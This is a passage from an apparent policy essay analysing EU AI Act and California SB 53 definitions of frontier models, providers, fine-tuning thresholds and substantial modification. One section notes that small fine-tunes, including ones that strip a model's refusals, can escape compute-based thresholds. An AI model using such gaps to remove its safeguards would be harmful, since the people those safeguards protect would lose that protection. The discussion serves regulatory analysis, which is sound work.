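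**Capability tests.** Evaluators can instead try to find out directly whether a model can do what the legislature fears, such as carry out a cyberattack without human help. This deals with distillation, inference and efficiency together, since how the model acquired the ability doesn't matter. It could also apply to specialised models such as ESM3, which California's definition excludes because they are not foundation models. Brundage and colleagues suggest using one threshold for general ability and others for specific risks, with any one being sufficient.

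The result of a capability test depends on how the tester runs it. A model may fail with one set of tools and succeed with a better one, or succeed only after a thousand attempts. A law that relied on such tests would have to specify how much effort and inference to use, and be updated as methods improved. Even then, a failure would not prove that the model lacked the ability.

Capability tests also give developers little early certainty about whether the law will cover a model, because they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. And if the law applied to any model that fails a safety test, everyone with a model would have to run the test to learn whether it covered them. A low compute threshold could solve this second problem. For example, developers could run a standard set of tests on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only developers whose models had worrying results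 would owe the full duties. This would still miss a distilled model below 10^25, but it would miss far fewer models than a single threshold of 10^26.

California has started to create the institutions such a system would need. According to the November announcement, Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

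Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act sets a standard based on the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider whose model matches them must notify the Commission even if the model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so the strictest class includes any efficient or distilled model that meets this standard.

The word "match" leaves unclear how close to the best a model must be. If it means equal, only a few models would qualify at any time, and those of a company slightly behind the leader would not. Other definitions allow a time lag. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance is at most a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

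Suppose the best model scored 60 on a set of benchmarks a year ago, the best one today scores 75, and Halden's new model scores 65. Halden's model is well behind today's best, so it probably does not match the most advanced models under Article 3(64), but it qualifies under both of the other definitions because it beats the best model from a year ago.

If progress then stopped for a year, a new model would have to score above 75 to count as a frontier model under the Forum's definition, so one that only matched the earlier model's score would not qualify. Brundage and colleagues recognise this weakness in time-based definitions and warn that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. They include whole systems as well as models, which helps with inference because the benchmarks then measure performance with the extra reasoning and tools.

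A deeper problem with all of these comparisons is that they move with the frontier, and the danger may not. If a model can give a novice real help with a pathogen in 2026, a model with the same ability will be just as helpful in 2030, when it may be far behind the best. A comparison would then release it from the strictest duties. That is sensible if society has developed defences by then, or if so many equivalent models are available that regulating one more would achieve nothing. Otherwise, a fixed test for that particular ability is better.

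A regulator could make a comparison easier for companies to plan around by publishing the benchmarks and the current qualifying score every few months.

**Tests based on the company.** Legislators could also decide which companies to cover and apply the duties to everything those companies develop. Michigan's House Bill 4668 takes this approach. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and applies to companies that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model.

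Spending is a better measure than revenue for a laboratory with few sales, and it is not hard to verify because accountants already audit large companies' spending. A company also knows its budget in advance. The definition would need to specify which costs count and how to value them, for example whether to value a chip the company bought three years ago at its purchase price or at what it would cost to rent.

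It matters just as much whether a statute requires both measures or only one. Under the FRONTIER Act pending in Congress, a "large" developer must meet both a revenue test and a spending test, so a laboratory that spends a lot but has no sales escapes the heavier duties. The Act would cover that laboratory if either test were enough. California could also cover such laboratories by defining a large frontier developer as one with either $500 million in revenue or a specified amount of AI spending.

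A company-based definition suits duties that concern the whole organisation, like protecting model weights or investigating incidents. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole organisation, because risk also comes from its hardware and management, and a model can cause harm without reaching the public. This approach also covers distilled models made by large companies, but not a small company that distils a powerful model for a few million dollars.

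Broad wording can make it unclear who is covered. The November recommendations in California refer to baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would avoid every gap discussed so far, but the legislature would have to decide whether "AI companies" includes Airbnb, or a five-person firm that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model. Curl proposes a compromise for California in which a model's compute accumulates across companies, but only those with a substantial AI development business count as frontier developers. "Substantial" would also need a definition, although Airbnb and Google are easy cases.

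### Who can change the definitions?

All of these tests will need revision, so it matters who can revise them and how quickly. Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission must amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months, or six if either extends the period.

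The Act contains no formula or timetable for these changes. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. That would leave fewer middling models in the systemic-risk class, but the Commission would have to find and designate more of the dangerous models itself.

California's Department of Technology has much less power. Under SB 53, it can only recommend changes in the definition of a frontier model to the legislature, though Curl writes that it "can update" the definition. It must do so by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department accepted public comments until June 2026. As of August, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, listed no completed report.

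The Institute for Law and AI had predicted that powers to update definitions would probably be removed from California's AI bills if nobody important defended them. SB 53 fits the prediction well, because late amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covers. The Institute's own example, SB 1047, was not quite right, because that bill would have let a state agency reset its compute threshold from 2027.

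The legislature is slow to change a definition. If it acted on a recommendation from January 2027 and the governor signed the bill that autumn, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028. Over that year, frontier training compute could grow about fivefold, at the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020. There are still reasons to leave the decision to legislators. They are accountable to voters, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has good reason to object if an agency can suddenly change its duties, though a transition period would meet most of that objection.

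The department's instructions also limit the gaps it can address. It reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and must aim for the last to cover "well-resourced" developers. That wording would support adding a spending test, since a laboratory with $5 billion in the bank is well resourced. But the definition of "frontier model" must apply to "foundation models at the frontier", so a specialised biological model would remain outside it. The same phrase makes it awkward for the department to recommend covering cheap models that have a dangerous ability but are no longer near the frontier.

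Congress could restrict the department further. SB 53 requires it to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, to the extent consistent with SB 53's purposes. If the FRONTIER Act passed and a federal official raised the threshold to 10^27, the department would have to consider recommending the same figure for California. If it preferred a lower one, it would need to explain why that better served the state's law.

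## When does fine-tuning create a new model with a new provider?

Many companies fine-tune another company's powerful model on their own data. A law about AI models then has to settle whether the result is still the original developer's model or a new one for which the company that fine-tuned it is responsible. The EU has a fairly precise but non-binding rule for this. California's SB 53 has no separate rule, and two of its definitions support different answers.

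### Who is the provider?

Article 3(3) of the EU AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose AI model as a person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition applies even if the provider gives the model away, and wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU.

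The European Commission's GPAI guidelines apply this definition to some common arrangements. If Halden, the invented company, pays a contractor to train a model and then sells the model, Halden is the provider. If Halden uploads its model to a website that hosts models for download, Halden is still the provider, not the website. If a consortium has several organisations build a model and then releases it, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. A university that coordinates such a project should probably find out whether it is the provider before the release, since it could owe a provider's duties even if its partners did most of the training.

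Suppose Halden sells its model only in the United States, and a customer there builds it into a tutoring app that it later sells in the EU. Under the guidelines, the model is then on the Union market, and Halden is normally its provider. But if Halden has clearly and unequivocally excluded any distribution or use of the model in the EU, including inside other companies' products, the tutoring company becomes the provider, even though it has not changed the model's weights. It would have to document training it did not carry out and, if the model poses systemic risk, meet the safety duties too. The Commission wants every GPAI model used in the Union to comply with the Act. The tutoring company would usually be better off choosing a different model.

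Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company that offers its staff an existing model as "PromptCompany-GPT" should count as the model's provider, because the AI Act already treats rebranding this way for high-risk AI systems. The company could avoid this by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". The analogy has some appeal, but Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and a company that only puts its name on a model has done neither.

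### The original developer's own changes

Halden will probably keep training its model after release. This does not create a new model, however much further training Halden does or pays someone else to do, because the guidelines count all of a provider's later development as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Halden used 3 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and then 10^26 for reinforcement learning, it would still have one model.

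The EU AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, would have treated a developer's changes to its own model as creating a distinct model if they used more than about 3 × 10^21 operations, for the ordinary duties, or 3 × 10^24, for the systemic-risk duties. At the chip price assumed earlier, 3 × 10^24 operations cost about $3.4 million, so a large developer could have passed the higher threshold with a routine update. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the draft with the final text and confirms that the final text applies a compute threshold only to downstream companies.

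As the model changes, Halden must still keep its documentation up to date and continuously assess and reduce systemic risk, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. No particular amount of further training triggers a full new assessment, so when Halden does one depends largely on what it treats as a key decision.

The lifecycle rule also affects deadlines. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies that deadline to those models throughout their lifecycle. A developer can therefore keep improving an old model without losing the later deadline, while a rival that released an equally capable new model in autumn 2025 had to comply immediately.

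Distillation is hard to classify under this scheme. The Commission's broad reading of "model" suggests that a student model can be part of its teacher's lifecycle, but a student that Halden trains from random weights on a huge amount of text has arguably had its own large pre-training run.

It can be unclear who made the change, as when a customer fine-tunes Halden's model by uploading data to Halden's servers and never receives the weights. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. Halden keeps that control here, so the customer would probably not become a provider. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that later answers from the Commission also link responsibility to control over the resulting system.

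### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier, who is neither the original provider nor working for it, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The AI Act does not specify when a change is significant, so the European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

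The threshold is relative because training on the same dataset takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. The pre-trained model in the earlier worked example has 400 billion parameters and took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, so its threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or about 5 trillion tokens of further training. Fine-tuning all its parameters on 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

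The modifier needs to know how much compute was used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot be expected to know this and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of a legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 10^23 otherwise.

| Original model's training compute | Line if the modifier knows the figure | Line if the modifier cannot know or estimate it |
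|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 (no systemic risk) | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3.6 × 10^25 (systemic risk) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^26 (systemic risk) | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

For the largest model in the table, the fallback threshold is one-thirtieth of the ordinary one. At the same chip price, a modification that reaches the ordinary threshold costs $112 million, and one that reaches the fallback costs $3.7 million. The gap is wider for the smallest model, where the fallback is one-ninetieth of the ordinary threshold and a modification costing about $37,000 would cross it.

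So two companies could make the same change to the same model, and only the one that doesn't know the original figure would become a provider. The fallback encourages modifiers to find or estimate the figure, but the original provider may not have to tell them. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the documentation that providers keep for the AI Office covers computational resources, while the list of what they give downstream companies includes the architecture and parameters but not compute. Giving those companies the figure would remove most of the problem.

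Another weakness is that nobody has to add up modifications by different companies. Suppose a model is trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and four companies in turn each add 30 percent to the total so far. The final version has had about 8.6 × 10^26 operations of training, nearly three times the original amount, but none of the four has exceeded the threshold if each compares its own work with the model it received. The guidelines also do not specify whether one company must add together several small changes of its own, though it would be odd if it could avoid the rule by pausing between training runs.

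### What the new provider owes

If the original model does not pose systemic risk, the new provider's duties are limited to its modification. It must document the changes it made, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover the data it used to make them.

If the original model poses systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. The guidelines do not limit these safety duties to the modification, which is sensible because nobody can test a change separately from the model that contains it.

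A modification can also take a model over the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose the original took 8 × 10^24 operations and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the modifier has added only 31 percent. Hacker and Holweg report that the draft guidelines would have made such a modifier a provider. They approve of this rule, because companies could otherwise avoid the strict duties by splitting development between them. The final guidelines contain no such rule for modifiers, which leaves a narrow gap for originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

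### Does compute measure the right kind of change?

The Commission set a high threshold so that ordinary fine-tuners would not become providers. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* pointed out that many businesses in the EU do not develop their own models. If every bank or hospital that adapted a model to its own documents became a provider, thousands of organisations would have to write policies and summaries for changes that hardly affect safety. Many would probably stop fine-tuning or ignore the law.

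The main objection to the Commission's one-third criterion is that a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. Their example is an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hateful posts from 4chan. They use it to argue that modifiers must sometimes count as providers, since the original developer may know nothing about the change. The Commission accepted that conclusion, but under its criterion this organisation would almost certainly not be a provider. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge have also seen institutions quickly change what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets.

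The strength of the objection depends on the kind of change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, points out that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable, if rough, way to find modifiers who have given a model substantial new abilities, but a poor way to find those who have trained a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, because the model may already have the necessary knowledge and the modifier only has to remove the refusals.

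Even for new abilities, the one-third threshold is more of a guess than a measurement. The Commission bases it on an "expectation" that a modification of that size will change the model significantly. Pacchiardi and colleagues concluded that regulators need experiments to learn how compute relates to changes in behaviour, partly because some methods of fine-tuning need much less compute than others. They proposed modifying several models by different amounts and measuring the results, but did not run the experiments.

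For the measurement, they would score each model on four broad cognitive abilities and add up the differences:

d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

Here o stands for the original model's scores and a for the altered model's. If the original scores 4, 3, 5 and 2 and the altered model scores 4, 4, 5 and 4, the distance is 3. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference, which would be 2, because successive changes in the same direction accumulate. The sum would help with the four companies that each add 30 percent. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

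Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered comparing the two models' answers question by question, since models with equal scores can make different mistakes. This is better at finding narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. Neither method is designed to detect missing safeguards. A model that has only stopped refusing requests could have almost the same ability scores as before. They acknowledge that a model's "propensities", and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they suggest measuring propensities as well but leave that to future work.

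Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a second way to become a provider. Every modifier would carry out a "consequence scan", a structured look at what could go wrong, and would become a provider if the scan revealed major new risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass, but fine-tuning on hate speech would fail no matter how little compute it used. The scan would also cover changes that involve no training, such as system prompts and document databases, although Hacker and Holweg expect these to make someone a model provider only in unusual cases.

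This deals with the objection directly but loses much of the certainty that makes the compute rule attractive. A small company would have to decide for itself whether a risk was "major", and could be fined if the Commission disagreed. Someone who deliberately builds a weapons assistant is also unlikely to fill in the form. The scan would be most useful for well-meaning companies that take on more risk than they realise, such as one that fine-tunes a model on virology papers and then publishes the weights.

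The Commission could treat a small but dangerous modification as significant without new legislation, because its actual test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using a third of the original model's training compute is only an indicative criterion. But the guidelines list exceptions to the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models and none to this one. The Commission also describes the one-third threshold as if it were the whole test in its answers to common questions. A company that relied on those answers would have good reason to complain if the Commission later treated it as a provider for a small fine-tune.

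For smaller modifications, the main safeguard is the original provider. The guidelines justify the strict duties on large modifiers on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should take them into account. Developers can partly do this by fine-tuning their own models in harmful ways before release and observing the results. But Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique that could put a limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model, and doubted that one would appear soon.

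### SB 1047's fine-tuning clause

California's legislature had already faced this problem in a 2024 bill that was vetoed. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result would generally have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model did not cause critical harm.

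For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, this threshold was 30 percent, close to the EU's third. But because the threshold was a fixed number, it was only 10 percent for a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, while the EU's threshold rises with the original model's compute. An advantage of a fixed number is that a fine-tuner doesn't need to know exactly how much compute the original model used. An earlier draft seems to have used a fraction instead. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post by the blogger thezvi, discusses a clause requiring developers to give fine-tuners the information they needed to check the threshold, and paraphrases it as telling them the original compute so that they could divide by four.

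In a June 2024 analysis published by the California Legislature, a committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of its model against so much fine-tuning. It cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A third of 13 trillion is more than 20 million times that amount. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a change in behaviour may only be a change in tone, and the committee warned that the leaked figures might be unreliable. In response, it proposed letting a state body adjust the fine-tuning threshold from 2027.

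The later text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its clause on fine-tuned derivatives covers a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative under that clause, although it might have qualified under another clause once someone combined it with other software. The legislature presumably meant to include cheap fine-tunes, since those were what worried the committee.

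### Fine-tuning someone else's model under SB 53

SB 53 dropped both the fine-tuning threshold and the idea of a derivative. It has only a rule for counting compute and a definition of "frontier developer". Curl thinks the counting rule seems to include the compute used to train a base model, so Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen.

In the text on Counsel Stack, the counting rule in subdivision (i)(2) includes modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" and doesn't require the same company to have done the original run. Subdivision (h) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specifications in subdivision (i).

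Suppose a hotel company with $600 million in revenue downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it for customer service using another 10^22 operations. The fine-tuning would cost about $11,000 at the usual price.

On the broad reading, the total is 1.2001 × 10^26 operations, so the fine-tuned model is a frontier model. The hotel company trained it, since fine-tuning is a kind of training. Subdivision (h) refers to the specifications in subdivision (i), which include the original run, so the company meets them. It is then a large frontier developer and must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, even though it added less than a hundredth of one percent of the compute. It would have had no such duty if it had used the model without fine-tuning it.

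Under the narrow reading, the fine-tuned model is a frontier model, but whether the hotel company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the company itself used. It used 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it is not a frontier developer.

The narrow reading fits the text better. People do not normally say that a company "used" computing power that another company consumed before the first was involved. The broad reading also makes the words "has used" redundant, because anyone who had finished training a frontier model would automatically satisfy them. Curl does not discuss subdivision (h). The Future of Privacy Forum and the Carnegie Endowment both describe the threshold as covering initial training and later fine-tuning, but this description is consistent with either reading because it concerns the total computing power used for the model, not who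 supplied it. The legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier also supports the narrow reading.

But the narrow reading could also exempt a company that makes a very capable model. Suppose a serious AI developer adds 9 × 10^25 operations to the same base model, bringing the total to 2.1 × 10^26. The result might be one of the most capable models in the world, but the company has used less than 10^26 operations itself, so it is still not a frontier developer. Under the EU's rule it would be a provider, because the threshold for this base model is 4 × 10^25. Curl worries about this kind of gap too, and names Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI as companies that could avoid the law by fine-tuning open-weight models if the base model's compute did not count toward their total. A separate threshold for fine-tuning, like the one in SB 1047, would cover the serious developer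 and leave out the hotel company.

Under the narrow reading, the count in subdivision (i)(2) still has an effect. If Halden has already used more than 10^26 operations to train a model of its own, it is a frontier developer regardless of what it does next. If it then uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune another company's model, which was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and sells access to the result, it is deploying a frontier model and may have to publish a transparency report for that model.

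## When is a changed AI system legally a new one?

A frontier developer that has published a transparency report under SB 53 must publish another when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of the same model. The Act does not define the phrase, although a developer may change a model every few weeks. EU product law uses a similar term, "substantial modification", because a safety check covers a product as it was when it was checked. If someone later changes the product enough, the law treats it as a new one and requires a new check.

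### Product law

The usual test is in the European Commission's non-binding Blue Guide to EU product rules, as summarized in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. A change creates a new product if it alters the original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk. Someone must then also supply the changed product or put it into service. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, but need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. A software update can count as maintenance if it doesn't affect compliance.

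The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, makes a similar test binding. The change may be physical or digital, but the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If an update makes a warehouse robot worse at detecting people, and the remedy is better training data rather than a new guard, the update may fall outside the definition even though it has made the robot more dangerous.

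The Product Liability Directive uses the threshold for substantial modification in product safety law where there is one, and otherwise a test much like the Blue Guide's. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as its manufacturer, except for defects in parts that the modification did not affect. An original maker that substantially modifies its own product is already liable, so the main effect is to restart the ten-year period in which an injured person can claim.

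### The AI Act's test

The AI Act applies the idea to "high-risk" AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants and safety components of certain products. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system's release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose the provider assessed. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system modified in this way, even if the system stays with its current user.

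The word "affected" is hard to apply. It can't be limited to changes that make a system non-compliant, because such a system would fail its new assessment anyway. But almost any retraining affects accuracy a little, and accuracy is one of the requirements. Recital 128 suggests a broad reading, since it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. CERRE would ask whether performance, bias or robustness has changed significantly, or whether new functions bring new risks, and would leave routine updates outside the rule. Companies such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the members that gave CERRE support or input for its series of papers, would benefit from that reading. The reading is still sensible, because a provider that needed a new assessment for every small improvement might stop making improvements.

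The Commission has worked on a similar question for the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products and has a nearly parallel definition. According to CERRE, the test in the Commission's draft guidance is whether an update opens new routes for an attacker or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. The same method could work for AI, although the AI Act covers many more kinds of risk.

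Someone other than the original provider can also modify a system. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. This is likely to be a substantial modification, so under Article 25 the retailer becomes the provider and must carry out the new assessment. The vendor is no longer the provider of that system, but it must supply technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give the retailer access for testing. The result is less clear if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, which changes whom the system selects but not its code or training data.

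The definition also applies to one system at a time. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one vendor's software rates patients' surgical risk and another vendor's ward monitor uses the rating to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its software on newer patients, as its plan allowed, and the ratings become more accurate. The ward monitor may now perform worse, because its provider tested it with the old ratings. Nobody has modified the monitor, so the provider has no obvious reason to reassess it.

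For catastrophic risk, the more important limit is that Article 3(23) applies only if there is a conformity assessment to compare the change with. A general chatbot that nobody intends for a high-risk purpose has never had one, so an update that made it far better at planning cyberattacks would not be a substantial modification. The duties to assess that update would come from the separate rules on general-purpose models.

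### Dates and guidance

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, whose narrower definition will therefore matter more for robots.

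A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Recital 177 of the AI Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That test is awkward to apply to an older system, which may have had no initial conformity assessment in which anyone could have foreseen the change. The exemption also gives providers a reason to launch a system before the rules apply and then leave its design alone, even if a new design would be safer.

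Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In January 2026, *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), on the EU website Interoperable Europe, announced that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming. The draft that Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) publicised in May, in *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), concerns which systems count as high-risk.

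### American definitions

SB 53 leaves much of the decision about when a changed model counts as new to the developer. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The company must follow its framework or face a penalty, which makes its criterion enforceable. A smaller frontier developer doesn't need a framework, so it has no statutory definition or published criterion to apply.

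The Act also doesn't specify what kind of change counts. A large developer's report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, so it would make sense to count only changes that could alter that risk. On this reading, a developer would need a new report if its model stopped refusing questions about pathogens, but not if the model became much better at poetry.

California's AB 2013, which xAI has challenged in court, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. They must do so again before releasing a "substantial modification", which the law defines as an update that materially changes functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. This is an obvious definition for a court to consider when interpreting SB 53, since the same legislature wrote both laws. But it suits AB 2013 poorly, because a developer could retrain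 a model on an entirely new dataset without materially changing its functionality or performance, and would then have no duty to update the summary.

Colorado's 2024 Act on discrimination by high-risk AI systems defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. It exempted a change to a system that continues to learn if the deployer had determined the change in advance during its initial impact assessment and the technical documentation included it. Colorado's legislature replaced the Act in 2026, so companies there must use the replacement's text instead of this definition.

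The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for planned changes. Normally, the manufacturer of an FDA-cleared medical device must make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, a federal statute has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan describes the planned changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that keeps to the plan can make those changes without a new submission.

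### A model retrained every month

Suppose Halden, the invented company, builds a medical triage assistant on its frontier model. Patients describe their symptoms, and the assistant advises them whether to seek emergency care. Halden retrains the model each month on new data and tests it on the same 1,000 urgent cases. At the initial assessment, the assistant correctly recommends emergency care in 90 percent of them. Each update lowers the score by two percentage points, so after six updates it is 78 percent.

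Halden's initial assessment and its plan for the FDA both allowed for monthly retraining as long as the score stayed at or above 85 percent. Every law in the table is assumed to apply to the assistant, except in the machinery row, which uses a hypothetical robot with a similar decline in its ability to detect people.

| Test | After the first update (88%) | After the sixth (78%) | Result if the change counts |
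|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide | No, because Halden foresaw it | Yes | New check as a new product |
| Machinery Regulation | No, if the maker foresaw it | Only if it calls for new guards or similar measures | New assessment |
| Product Liability Directive | Follows the safety rules | Follows the safety rules | Ten-year period restarts |
| AI Act | No, because Halden foresaw it | Yes | New conformity assessment |
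| SB 53 | Depends on Halden's criterion | Depends on Halden's criterion | New transparency report |
| AB 2013 | Probably not | Yes | New summary of training data |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (replaced) | Only with a new risk of discrimination | Only with a new risk of discrimination | New impact assessment |
| FDA plan | No, it is within the plan | Yes, it is outside the plan | New submission before release |

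Under the AI Act and the FDA plan, Halden reaches the limit with the third update, which scores 84 percent. By the sixth, the assistant misses 22 percent of emergencies instead of 10 percent. Colorado's definition would still not have covered this decline if it affected all patients equally, but probably would have if most of the extra mistakes affected older patients or people with limited English. AB 2013 does cover the decline, but it requires a description of the data, which would not tell a patient that the advice has become worse.

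### Describing future changes broadly

Under the AI Act, Halden should not be able to avoid a new assessment just by stating in advance that it "will retrain the model as needed". Annex IV requires a "detailed description" of predetermined changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. Article 43 has an exception for systems that continue to learn, but Recital 128 describes these as adapting automatically, so the exception may not cover a model that Halden's engineers retrain. Halden could instead rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23), but Annex IV would require the same detail.

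A wide plan also takes more work at the start, because Halden would have to show that the assistant complies at both 85 and 90 percent. CERRE describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice for the provider. The weakness is that the provider carries out the assessment itself for most of the purposes on the Act's list, including recruitment. An outside body might not read an overly wide plan until an authority investigated. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it, and its guidance asks that the plan cover specific changes the manufacturer can test.

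Even a detailed plan cannot guarantee the result, because retraining is partly random. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained nine language models to detect made-up answers, using four amounts of data and running each combination 59 times with different random seeds. In one combination, most runs scored about 97 percent, but about one in five fell below the required level. If Halden's monthly retraining failed that often, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93 percent. These were fairly small models on a narrow task, so the rate for a frontier model could be very different. But the experiment is a good reason for a plan to require a test of every new version as well as approval of the training method.

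Some systems change in ways their provider cannot describe in advance. An AI agent, for example, may store memories and adjust its behaviour as it works, without retraining. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. That would keep some useful products off the market, but a provider can hardly show that it foresaw a change it cannot trace.

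Where the Product Liability Directive's own test applies, a change that the manufacturer foresaw in its risk assessment is not a substantial modification. A customer who makes that change does not become the manufacturer, and the original maker may be liable for the result. Foreseeing a wide range of changes can therefore expand the original maker's liability. AB 2013 has no exception for planned changes.

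### Making many small changes

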